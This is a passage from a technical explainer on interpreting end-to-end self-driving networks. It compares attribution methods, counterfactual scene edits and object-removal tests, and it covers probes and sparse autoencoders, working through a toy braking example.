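Here aⱼ is the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that unit k received. The scores add up to the output only if the proportions leave out the constants that a network adds at each layer.

In the example, the scores depend on how the network implements the cap. Suppose it has one unit for the total evidence (1.8) and another for the excess over 1 (0.8), and subtracts the second from the first. The units then receive relevances of 1.8 and −0.8, and each divides its relevance between vehicle and shadow in the ratio 1.6 to 0.2, giving final scores of 0.89 and 0.11. Another network could produce the same command for every possible v and s by computing the shortfall below 1 and subtracting it from the constant 1. In this frame the shortfall is zero, so the whole output comes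 from the constant, and vehicle and shadow both score zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence on wiring as a defect, but an engineer who wants to know how one particular network reached its output may disagree. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which examines attribution on a simple chaotic system, recommends LRP for checking which variables a network relies on, and warns that the choice of propagation rule needs justification. Letzgus and colleagues describe a variant that makes the maps less noisy by giving extra weight to positive connections. LRP's main attraction is speed, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

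The last of the six, *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on the final convolutional layer. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and produce feature maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aₖ by its average gradient and adds the maps together:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

If v and s are the strengths of two feature maps, both weights are zero in the example and the heat map is blank. Cutting off negative values makes sense for a classifier, whose users want the evidence for a class. For a steering angle where positive means right, it deletes everything that pushed the car to the left. An engineer can recover this by making another map for −f. Versions of the method also differ in when they cut off negative values. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) drops feature maps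 with negative weights before adding, which can give a different heat map.

| Method | Vehicle | Shadow | Sum | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | effect of a very small change to this frame |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 | contributions as both inputs grow together from the baseline |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | braking lost when one input disappears |
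| Shapley values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | average braking gained by adding the input, over all orders |
| LRP | 0.89 or 0 | 0.11 or 0 | 1 or 0 | share of the signal inside one particular network |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients |

### Why the answers differ

The methods disagree only because of the cap. If the vehicle evidence were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the total would be 0.8, below the cap, and every method in the table would give 0.6 for the vehicle and 0.2 for the shadow (for plain gradients and Grad-CAM, after multiplying by the inputs). In the original frame, the vehicle alone is more than enough for full braking, and the methods differ in how they credit a contribution that wasn't needed.

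Each of these answers is calculated correctly, so the right choice of method depends on what the engineer wants to know. If a driver complains about this stop, occlusion is the most useful method, because it shows that the car would have braked just as hard without the shadow. To divide the whole command among its causes, the engineer needs integrated gradients or Shapley values. Plain gradients suit questions about small disturbances, such as whether slight camera noise would have changed the command.

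An engineer investigating phantom braking needs to know what the shadow does on an otherwise empty road. There it would produce a command of 0.2, enough for a driver to notice. Occlusion misses this effect and gives the shadow a score of zero, while the Shapley value averages the 0.2 with a zero to get 0.1. To find the fault, the engineer has to run the network with the shadow and without the vehicle. That takes one extra run in this example, but it is easy to forget when looking at a finished heat map.

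Some researchers have tried to choose between attribution methods using axioms, properties that any fair division of credit should have. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy one well-known set. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of methods. Because different axioms single out different methods, they don't settle which method to use.

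Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit very differently. Suppose a network's output for setting the car moving is the smaller of two numbers, the evidence for a green light (1) and the evidence for a clear road (3). Integrated gradients give the green light all the credit, because its value is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because neither would have moved the car alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and values, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

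### The baseline is part of the question

Even when all the methods agree, changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. In the motorway example from earlier, the left lane line is 1.5 metres from the car's centre and the right line is 2.1 metres away. The offset to the middle of the lane is half the difference, (2.1 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = 0.3 metres to the right. For a formula this simple, each score is the weight times the difference from the baseline. If the baseline sets both distances to zero, the right line contributes 1.05 metres and the left line −0.75, so the left line appears to work against the correction. If the baseline is a car in the middle of the lane, with both lines 1.8 metres away, each line contributes 0.15 metres. With either baseline, the baseline output is zero and the scores add up to 0.3. The centred car is the better choice here because it is a real situation in which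 no correction is needed.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline, after checking that the network's output for it is close to zero. That check matters for a steering network because its training doesn't force it to steer straight ahead when the picture is black. A black baseline can also understate the effect of shadows. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between frame and baseline, so a completely black pixel always scores zero and a dark one scores little, even if its darkness caused the braking. If a shadow is the suspected cause, a better baseline is the same road in full sun.

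The reference value for the output matters in a similar way. Letzgus and colleagues give the example of an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900. Both bidders deserve roughly half the credit for the price not being zero, but if the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, only the higher bidder explains the gain over 1,000. Similarly, if 0.9 is the reference for the braking command and only braking above it counts, the Shapley value of the vehicle is 0.1 and that of the shadow is 0, since the shadow alone never brings the command near 0.9. Letzgus and colleagues note that counting only the part above a reference can introduce a small bias. For LRP they propose retraining the network or rewriting its last layers, because subtracting the reference from the output barely changes how LRP divides the rest.

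### How NVIDIA explained PilotNet

PilotNet, NVIDIA's lane-following network, is an early case of attribution on a real car. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), it steered a converted Lincoln on public roads in New Jersey in 2016, while adaptive cruise control set the speed and a safety driver stood by. The network took a single camera image and output 1/r, where r is the turning radius, which is 0 on a straight road and 0.002 per metre on a bend with a radius of 500 metres. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

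The engineers wanted a heat map they could watch while the car drove. Grad-CAM would have been too coarse for the kind of network they were building. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes two related steering networks. In one of them, the input image is 640 pixels wide and 135 high, but the last convolutional layer is a single row of 17 cells. A heat map from that layer could separate left from right but not the road from the sky. Earlier layers have finer detail but also respond to many things unrelated to steering.

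VisualBackProp combines the layers in four steps:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the map of the deepest layer to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps point by point.
4. Repeat the enlarging and multiplying down to the input image, then scale the result to run from 0 to 1.

Because of the multiplication, a spot stays bright only if every layer was active there. The edge of a zebra crossing, for example, may activate the early layers, but it drops out of the map if the deeper layers don't respond to it. VisualBackProp and LRP produced maps that looked very similar, but on a laptop graphics card VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per image and LRP took 24.6. The engineers made this comparison on networks trained with public recordings from the online school Udacity, not on PilotNet.

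VisualBackProp gains speed by leaving out parts of the network's computation. Bojarski and colleagues show that a pixel's score is proportional to a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, where each path contributes the product of the activations along it. The sum leaves out the connection weights. They argue that this makes little difference when the filters are small, but the argument covers only the convolutional layers. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, so it is doubtful whether the map shows what contributed to the output.

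In the braking example, suppose v = 0.8 for the vehicle and s = 0.4 for the shadow are the activities at two places in the last convolutional layer, and everything before them is equal. VisualBackProp then draws the shadow half as bright as the vehicle. It would draw the same map if the shadow's weight were 5, zero or negative. The map shows where the convolutional layers were active, which is a good guide to the steering only if the later layers use that activity.

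Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of other cars. On a road without markings, they highlighted the cars parked along the edge, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass beside the road. In one frame they highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the engineers knew, was not in the training data.

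They also tested whether these regions controlled the steering. They selected all the pixels above a brightness threshold in the map and widened the selection by 30 pixels, an amount they had found by trial. Then they shifted only the selected pixels sideways, only the rest of the image, or the whole image, and recorded the median change in 1/r over 200 images for each size of shift. Shifting the selected pixels changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

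This is real evidence, because the engineers changed the input and measured the output. It shows that the highlighted regions together had most of the influence on the steering, but not that each highlighted object mattered. The lane lines could account for the whole effect, and the construction vehicle for none of it. A median over 200 images also reveals little about the few in which the map was wrong. And a drawing program that marked lane lines and road edges, without any access to PilotNet, might well have passed the same test. Later researchers devised stricter tests, such as scrambling the network and checking whether the map changes.

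The PilotNet group kept showing highlighted regions as the network developed. By mid-2020, PilotNet produced a path instead of a single steering value and drove about 500 km on motorways between takeovers. In their 2020 account, Bojarski and colleagues include a map of these regions for a snow-covered road, but also write that high performance requires giving up fine-grained explanation. They thought no written set of rules could match a network on such a road.

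### Transformers, several cameras and video

Many newer driving networks contain a transformer, which divides its input into pieces called tokens and computes attention weights, the amounts of information each token takes from every other. These weights look like a ready-made heat map because the network already produces them and they add up to 1. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, the driving model CIL++. A convolutional network turns each image from three cameras, which together cover 180 degrees, into a grid of tokens. A four-layer transformer combines the tokens from all three cameras, and the model then averages them and computes steering and acceleration commands.

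To draw an attention map, one chooses a layer, averages the weights over its parallel parts (four in this model) and over all receiving tokens, and overlays the result on the three images. Porres and colleagues report that the activation maps from CIL++ were "far from human-readable", even when the model drove perfectly. They then added a training penalty for attention outside vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. This gave clearer maps and better driving in the CARLA simulator, especially when training data were scarce. However, because the method changes the training, the maps are no longer a post-hoc explanation, and their clarity partly reflects the penalty. One would still have to check that the commands depend on the areas with high attention.

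There are several reasons not to read attention as attribution. In CIL++, steering and acceleration share the same attention weights, so a left turn and the braking that goes with it have the same map. *FLUID* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) discusses attention sinks, where a transformer puts a disproportionate share of its attention on tokens that carry little information. It adds a gate to the network to prevent this, and its test tasks include lane-keeping. High attention can also fall on parts of the image that don't affect the output. Zablocki and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Kim and Canny covered each bright patch of an attention map in turn and measured whether the network's predictions got worse. Kim and Canny filtered out about 60% of the patches as spurious.

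The general methods still work on a transformer, because integrated gradients need only its gradients and occlusion needs only its outputs. A planner that scores candidate paths has no single output to explain, but the engineer can attribute the difference between two scores. In the earlier example with the cyclist, the path that brakes gently scored 9.46 and the path that swings out scored 9.04, so the engineer would divide the difference of 0.42 among the regions of the image. A region counts only if it affects the two scores differently, so lane lines that raise both equally drop out. The engineer chooses a rival path instead of a reference value. To learn why the car braked, the engineer would compare the planner's chosen path with a similar one at constant speed.

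When a model uses several cameras, an engineer should compute the scores for all the images together and show them on one colour scale. If each image has its own scale, the brightest spot in a side camera's image looks as important as the brightest spot in the front camera's image, although it may have had a hundredth of the effect.

In video, a cyclist who appears in eight successive frames is still visible in seven after the engineer covers one, so occlusion can give every frame a score near zero, just as it did with the shadow. Covering the cyclist in all eight frames at once avoids this. The choice of baseline also changes what the scores measure. With eight black frames as the baseline, they reflect everything in the scene, while with eight copies of the latest frame they reflect only what changed, which is closer to asking whether the approach of the car ahead caused the braking. *Deep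 Steering* (2017) produced early heat maps for this kind of model by applying VisualBackProp to a network that used changes over time as well as single images.

Another approach is to make the outputs more specific. Zablocki and colleagues report that Sauer and colleagues (2018) applied Grad-CAM to a network that predicted named properties of a simulated scene, such as a red light or a hazard that requires a stop. Each property then had its own map, whereas in an end-to-end model, traffic lights, speed limits and other cars all affect the same command, so one map has to cover them all.

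### What a heat map leaves out

Zablocki and colleagues note that heat maps, which assign scores to places, show "where", while counterfactual explanations show "what". If a heat map highlights the car ahead, the network may have reacted to its brake lights, its growing size or its position in the lane. The difference matters because a network that relies on brake lights will fail when they are broken. Bojarski and colleagues recall in their 2020 account that DAVE, a small robot car that preceded PilotNet, tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. A heat map could have highlighted the sun, but it couldn't have shown whether the car was steering towards the brightness or the glare was hiding obstacles on that side.

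A map also does not show how parts of the image work together. In the example with the green light and the free road, each has a Shapley value of one half, but so would two causes that each supplied half the command independently. Removing one cause would stop the car in the first case and only halve the command in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that attribution does not explain such interactions or the logic of the network.

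A map of the camera image can't show the influence of inputs other than pixels. CIL++ also receives the car's speed and a navigation command, and adds both to the image tokens. The map would therefore not reveal the inertia problem described earlier, in which a network keeps the car stopped because its speed is low. It might even highlight a distant traffic light, so that the car appears to be waiting for the light. Attribution methods can score the speed along with the pixels, but whoever runs them has to include the speed and report its score beside the map.

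Decisions that depend on something's absence are even harder to explain. A car may change lanes because the next lane is empty, or keep going because no pedestrian is at the crossing. Suppose a network's command to proceed is g = max(0, 1 − 2v), where v is again the evidence for a vehicle. On an empty road, v = 0 and g = 1. The usual baseline is also v = 0, so the output is the same as at the baseline and the vehicle evidence scores zero, even though the network proceeds only because there is no vehicle. On a camera image, the map may highlight the empty tarmac, but the same map could equally mean that the network was following the texture of the road.

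The scores reflect the absence only when the baseline contains the missing thing. With v = 0.8 as the baseline, g is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual frame, so the vehicle evidence receives the full score of 1. For a camera image, this baseline would be the same street with a car in it, and the engineer has to decide which car to add and where.

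## What change in the scene would have changed the decision?

An engineer can leave the choice of what to add to a computer search. The search looks for a scene x′ that is close to the recorded scene x, looks real, and makes the model M give a different output y′, which the engineer has picked in advance. Such a scene is a counterfactual explanation. To find it, the computer minimises a sum of three penalties:

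outcome(M(x′), y′) + λ × distance(x, x′) + μ × unrealism(x′)

The outcome penalty is high as long as the model's output differs from y′. The distance penalty grows with every change to the scene, and the unrealism penalty grows as the image looks less like something a camera would record. The weights λ and μ balance the three penalties. If λ is too high, the search leaves the scene almost untouched and the decision stays the same, but if it is too low, the search also changes things that did not affect the decision. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues call the three goals validity, proximity and plausibility in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026).

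In the braking example, the command was min(1, 2v + 0.5s), with v = 0.8 for the vehicle and s = 0.4 for the shadow, and the car braked fully. If the engineer counts any command below 0.5 as releasing the brake, and the shadow stays at 0.4, then v must fall below 0.15 to release it. Reducing s alone never releases the brake, as occlusion had already shown. None of the attribution scores, including the vehicle's Shapley value of 0.9, shows how much weaker the evidence for a vehicle would have to be.

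The answer depends on how the engineer measures distance. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest solution lowers v to just under 0.15 and leaves the shadow unchanged. If it is the sum of their squares, the nearest solution lowers v to 0.19 and s to 0.25, because one large change adds more to the sum than two smaller ones. Someone who saw the second scene, with its fainter shadow, might wrongly conclude that the shadow had to fade for the brake to release.

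The explanation also depends on the threshold. On an otherwise empty road, the shadow alone produces a command of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, there is nothing to explain, but if it is 0.1, the search returns a weaker shadow.

### Why a search over pixels fails

A real network receives pixels, not v and s. A colour picture of 512 by 256 pixels has 393,216 numbers, and a direct search may change all of them. Suppose that taking any one number from its minimum to its maximum shifts the total under the cap by only 0.001. If the search moves every number by one step out of 255, each in the direction that reduces braking, and the effects add up, the total falls by 1.54, from 1.8 to 0.26. This releases the brake, even though the picture looks exactly like the original.

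This is an adversarial input. It meets the outcome goal and is only a tiny distance from the original input, but it gives the engineer no reason for the braking that a person could understand. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial inputs are formally equivalent, and attribute the difference to what the changes mean. The engineer could train the network to resist such tiny changes, but Oueslati and colleagues note that robust models are often much less accurate. The engineer would also then be explaining a different network from the one in the car.

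Most researchers instead restrict the search to realistic pictures with a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, known as a latent code, into an image. They first find the code z₀ that best reproduces the recorded frame, then search for a nearby code that changes the decision:

outcome(M(G(z)), y′) + λ × distance(z₀, z)

The unrealism penalty is no longer needed, because every candidate comes from a generator trained to draw believable pictures. The generator can easily turn a red light green, but it can barely produce a precise pattern of invisible changes across 393,216 numbers.

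### STEEX and the appearance of the scene

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, made this work for street scenes, where earlier methods had mostly handled portraits. STEEX proceeds in four steps:

1. A segmentation network labels each pixel with one of 20 classes, such as road, truck or tree.
2. An encoder computes a separate code for each class, describing its appearance in this frame.
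3. A generator redraws the frame from the label map and the codes.
4. The search adjusts the codes in 100 small steps towards the chosen output, keeping the label map fixed and using the sum of squared changes as the distance.

They explained a classifier that labels a frame "move forward" or "stop/slow down". They trained it on BDD-OIA, 20,000 driving scenes annotated with the possible actions, and ran the search on frames from the larger BDD100k collection. The search changed the classifier's output more than 99.5% of the time. On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, its images scored 58.8, against 141.6 for an older method. Another older method, DiVE, produced almost uniformly grey images.

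Typical edits changed the colour of a traffic light or switched the brake lights of the car ahead on or off. In one frame the search made both changes at once, so it was unclear whether both were necessary. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the user restrict the search to chosen classes. When they allowed only the traffic light to change, turning it green was enough for "move forward", although a stopped car still blocked the way. In other frames, a green or red gleam on the front of a building flipped the decision. A heat map over the traffic light or the building could not have revealed these faults. Jacob and colleagues present them as single examples and do not count how often they occur.

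Tests on portraits give some evidence that the edits depend on the model and not just on the generator. Jacob and colleagues trained three classifiers to judge whether a person was young, each from a different part of the picture. The search mainly changed the hair for the classifier that saw only the top, wrinkles for the one that saw the middle, and facial hair and the neck for the one that saw the bottom. Portraits also show why the distance penalty is needed. In a test with a smile classifier, a face-recognition network matched 97.6% of the edited faces to the original person when the search used the penalty, but only 65.2% without it.

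Since STEEX keeps the label map fixed, it can change what a car looks like but can't move, remove or add one. It also uses one code for all cars, so it tends to restyle every car in the picture even if only one matters.

### OCTET and the position of objects

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions with a generator that builds a street scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a list of numbers for its appearance. In a well-trained generator, each blob corresponds to a separate element of the scene. A blob whose size is zero or negative does not appear, so the search can insert a car by enlarging a hidden blob. The generator learns this from pictures without object labels.

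Finding the starting code takes more care here than in STEEX. An encoder makes a first estimate, then a search refines it until the redrawn frame looks like the original and produces similar activity inside the decision model. The search for a counterfactual then measures distance by adding up the absolute changes to all blobs. As in the braking example, this distance favours changing only a few things.

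Zemni and colleagues explained classifiers that predict whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, by searching for changes to the scene that would reverse a prediction. For "forward" and "stop", the search changed the gap to the car in front or, when limited to changes in appearance, the brake lights. In one frame where the classifier predicted that the car could turn left, moving a parked yellow car further left or drawing a double line on the road reversed the prediction. The classifier had therefore relied partly on the absence of an obstacle and of a line. Attribution can show this only if somebody thinks of the right baseline.

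OCTET was also applied to a network that marks the driveable area, which is closer to lane-keeping. The edited pictures indicated that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as driveable but not one behind a double yellow line. However, none of the models in the STEEX and OCTET experiments steers or brakes a car. A classifier's mistake in reporting that the car can go is a reason for caution about such networks, but it does not show that any planner has the same fault.

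Zemni and colleagues then tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. They built a flaw into a "turn right" classifier by making its answer also depend on cars on the left of the road. Twenty people saw frames, the classifier's decisions and counterfactuals, while another twenty saw only the frames and decisions. All then had to predict the classifier's answers for new frames. The group with counterfactuals was right 70% of the time, and the other group 52.5%, barely better than guessing. When asked to describe the classifier, 65% of the group with counterfactuals mentioned the left side, so about a third still missed the flaw. Nobody in the other group mentioned it. The effect is large, though the study was small. Because the comparison group saw no explanations, the result does not show that counterfactuals work better than heat maps.

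### Image editors and world models

A counterfactual explains one frame, so someone has to look through many of them to find a general pattern. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, presents GIFT, which automates this search. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, lists the differences between each frame and its counterfactual. A language model then proposes general explanations from these lists. For the flawed classifier, these included dense traffic in the left lane, but also a wet road and a bright dashboard. GIFT drops the explanations that do not correlate with the classifier's output and tests the rest with an image editor, for example by adding traffic to the left lane in some frames and removing it in others. Zablocki reports effects of 27% to 51%, where 100% would be a perfect causal effect. He also reports that the planted flaw was detected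 100% of the time with GIFT, but does not state how many people or trials this covers.

Many newer image editors are diffusion models, which learn to produce a picture by removing noise step by step. To make a counterfactual, one adds enough noise to the frame to erase its details, then removes the noise while steering towards a picture that gives the chosen output. Oueslati and colleagues explain that the steering normally depends on the decision model's response to half-noisy pictures, which it was not trained to handle. One remedy is to estimate a clean picture at each step, but this takes around 1,800 steps for a single counterfactual. Their method steers through named concepts built into the diffusion model. They benchmarked it on portraits, so its value for street scenes is still unknown.

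*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a simpler form of image editing to check what a driving planner's internal units respond to. A detector lists the objects in the front-camera image, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit of a permitted kind, and a diffusion model applies it. The planner then runs again with the edited image and all other inputs unchanged. This avoids the long search, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest change that would alter the decision. The vision-language model picks an edit without information about what the planner is sensitive to. If the planned path stays the same, the engineer has ruled out one edit but still doesn't know which change would have altered the path.

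Editing a single frame also can't show what would have happened next. World models, networks that predict future camera images from past ones and the car's movements, can generate a continuation, but it may omit events that occurred in the recording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* Suppose a recording shows a car emerging from a side street, and an investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. A world model usually receives only the images up to the moment of the change, plus the new path. It may then predict a believable future in which no car emerges, because its input doesn't show that one did.

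Zhang and colleagues measured this in the simulator CARLA, where they could replay the same events with a different path to get the true answer. Predictions from two world models did not match it. The results improved considerably when they copied the recorded objects into the new camera view and let the world model fill in only the parts that the recording did not show. Their replays last around a second, and other road users do not react to the changed path, so such replays would not be enough to investigate a four-second braking manoeuvre.

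### Removing one object and running again

The simplest counterfactual test is to remove an object and see whether the decision changes, which requires no search. On a test track, engineers can take away a traffic cone and repeat the approach, but they need several runs with and without it because light, speed and position will vary a little. In a simulator, they can delete the cone and keep everything else identical. In recorded frames, they have to paint it out.

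Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested how six published planners responded when pedestrians were removed from 246 recorded scenes from Singapore. They filled the pedestrian's outline with plausible background and compared the planned paths with and without the pedestrian over 2.5 seconds. A separate detector, which had found the pedestrian in every original image, still found one in 8.5% of the edited images.

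In most of the recordings the car was stationary, so Yang and colleagues also gave the planners a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. They then selected the 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, since detecting the pedestrian should change the plan in those cases. They counted a response as avoidance if the path moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both criteria.

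That figure needs some caution because the test combined a moving car's speed with pictures from a stationary one, which is an odd input, and because a planner that fails to react in one frame might react in the next. The rate was the same at the recorded speeds, but it rests on a single success in 53 cases. One of the six planners had also trained only in simulation. Even so, the test showed that one planner, DiffusionDrive, hardly depended on seeing the pedestrians, which the usual scores hide. It rarely reached them because it planned to drive only half as far as the human driver did.

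On a second set of frames, making the picture look like night moved every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. Three of the planners chose to go 12% to 37% faster, although a reasonable response to darkness would be to slow down, as careful drivers do.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed each detected object in turn from 210 scenes, producing 3,062 edited images. They ran NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 on each image and ranked the objects by how far removing them moved the planned path. A car ranked first in 37% of scenes, a person in 23% and a traffic light in 20%, though a tennis racket ranked first in one scene. Red lights should affect the path more than green ones, and they did. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one.

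The model's planning is partly random, so Panda and colleagues repeated everything with three random seeds. Only 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there, and fewer than 6% of all objects kept their exact rank. Much of the ranking in any single run is therefore noise, quite possibly including the tennis racket's place in it. They also blanked out every camera except the front one and supplied a still image, conditions far from those in which the model normally drives. An engineer who repeats such a test should first measure how far the path moves when only the seed changes.

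Removing objects one at a time can fail in the same way as occlusion. If either of two crossing pedestrians would be enough to stop the car, removing only one leaves the decision unchanged, so both appear irrelevant.

Some driving models write out a reason for their manoeuvre. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes deleting from the scene the object given as the reason, then running the model again. If the text changes but the path does not, the stated reason probably had little effect on the driving.

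One can also remove a road user without painting over the image. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) does this inside the planner SparseDrive, by setting the numbers that represent one detected object to zero and rerunning only the planning stage. This leaves no smudge on the image, but it requires access to the planner's internals and does not test whether the object was perceived correctly from the camera images. The planning stage may also never have received a row of zeros in training.

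### Where counterfactuals mislead

Several counterfactuals may be equally close. If a car drives on at a green light with a clear road ahead, either a red light or a pedestrian would have stopped it. Which is closer depends on how the distance measure weighs a few recoloured pixels against an added person, and nothing about driving determines that weighting. Jacob and colleagues observe that even with a complete list of possible changes, the user would still have to work out which ones are relevant. An engineer who sees only the red-light counterfactual can conclude that a red light could have stopped the car, but should not infer that the network ignores pedestrians. Restricting the search to one object at a time helps if the engineer thinks to check the relevant object.

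Edits may also change more than the engineer intended. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only one class to change, other parts of the picture still differed slightly, because the generator does not reproduce the original frame perfectly. A basic precaution is to run the model on the generator's unedited copy of the frame first and check that the decision is still the same. Yang and colleagues measured the side effects of painting by putting the same kind of patch on empty road, which moved the paths 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. An edit also has to be consistent across sensors and frames. If the pedestrian disappears from the front camera but remains in a side camera, the laser scan or the previous frames, the model receives contradictory evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted the matching laser points and used only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

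The hardest limitation to detect is that the generator cannot draw some rare cases. STEEX and OCTET find only changes that their generators can draw, and those generators learned from BDD100k, the dataset that BDD-OIA extends and from which the decision models also learned. A situation missing from the recordings may therefore be unfamiliar to both the generator and the decision model, so the search is least able to examine the model where it had the least training data. If no search produces an overturned lorry that makes the car brake, the decision model may be unable to recognise one, or the generator may never have learned to draw one.

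## What do the units inside the network stand for?

Heat maps and edited scenes relate the camera image to the driving command but leave out everything in between. An engineer can also examine the network's internal units to find out whether it can tell an overturned lorry from an empty road at all. Each unit produces one number per frame, its activity, and representation methods try to match these numbers with concepts. The obvious approach is to collect the frames in which one unit is most active and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. For example, a single unit may be active for lorries, wet tarmac and bridge pillars.

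### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) gives for robot-control networks, is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activity.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to register a cyclist, a toll barrier and a shadow across the road. It can't give each its own unit, but it can use three patterns:

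cyclist = (1, 0), toll barrier = (0, 1), shadow = (0.6, 0.8)

The first unit is active for cyclists and shadows, and the second for toll barriers and shadows. No unit stands for the shadow alone, but the next layer can distinguish the three patterns. Confusion arises only when concepts occur together. A cyclist at a toll barrier would produce (1, 1), which has almost the same proportions as the shadow pattern. This does little harm because cyclists rarely ride through toll stations. Larger layers can hold many more patterns that overlap only slightly.

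Superposition makes tests on single units misleading. If an engineer switches off a unit that responds to both cyclists and shadows to see whether it matters for detecting cyclists, the network's response to shadows changes too. It makes more sense to look for directions, which are fixed proportions of activity across many units.

### Probes and concept vectors

An engineer who knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe. This takes a set of frames with labels (shadow or no shadow) and the layer's activity h for each one. The network itself stays frozen. The engineer fits only one weight per unit and a constant:

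score = w · h + b

In the example, weights of (1, 1) and a constant of −1.2 give the shadow a score of 0.2 and the cyclist and toll barrier scores of −0.2 each, so a positive score means "shadow". If the probe also works on new frames, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it fails, the layer may still contain the information in a more complicated form.

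An accurate probe may reveal little about a network, because the concept may be just as easy to read from the network's input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, therefore train a second probe on the raw input and report how much better the probe inside the network does. Probes also tend to test for the present state of the scene, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that a controller needs to represent what its own actions will lead to. For example, a probe may find the current gap to the car ahead in a network that doesn't represent how the gap will shrink if the controlled car keeps its speed.

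The weights of a probe also define a direction, known as a concept activation vector. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) describes how researchers fit one to labelled examples. A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) then measures how sensitive the output f is to a small change in that direction, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. For a single frame, the calculation is

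sensitivity = w · ∂f/∂h

If raising the first unit's activity by 1 increases the braking command by 0.3, and raising the second's by 1 increases it by 0.1, the sensitivity to the shadow vector (1, 1) is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A positive value suggests that more shadow means more braking. Because the calculation relies on gradients, it has the same weakness as plain gradients in the attribution example and gives zero when the braking command is already at its cap.

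A second problem is that the weights that best detect a concept may not match the pattern of activity the concept produces. The shadow vector is (1, 1), but a real shadow produces (0.6, 0.8). The difference is harmless here, but in a large layer, pushing the activity along a probe's weights may create a pattern that no real scene would produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors find only what somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network with an encoder, which turns the activity h into a code a, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activity from the code. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* uses this version:

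z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

a = z with all but the k largest entries set to zero

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and b are weights and constants that training adjusts. Training shrinks the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activity. The top-k rule in the middle line forces the code to describe each frame with few active units. Other designs instead add to the loss a penalty on the code's total activity, and a heavier penalty leaves fewer units active, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). Each code unit has its own direction, a column of W_dec. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), every column has length one, so a unit's activity directly gives the pattern's strength.

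In the two-unit layer, suppose training has found the three patterns, the constants are zero, and k = 1. A frame produces the activity (0.9, 0.1). The encoder multiplies it by each pattern:

- cyclist: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
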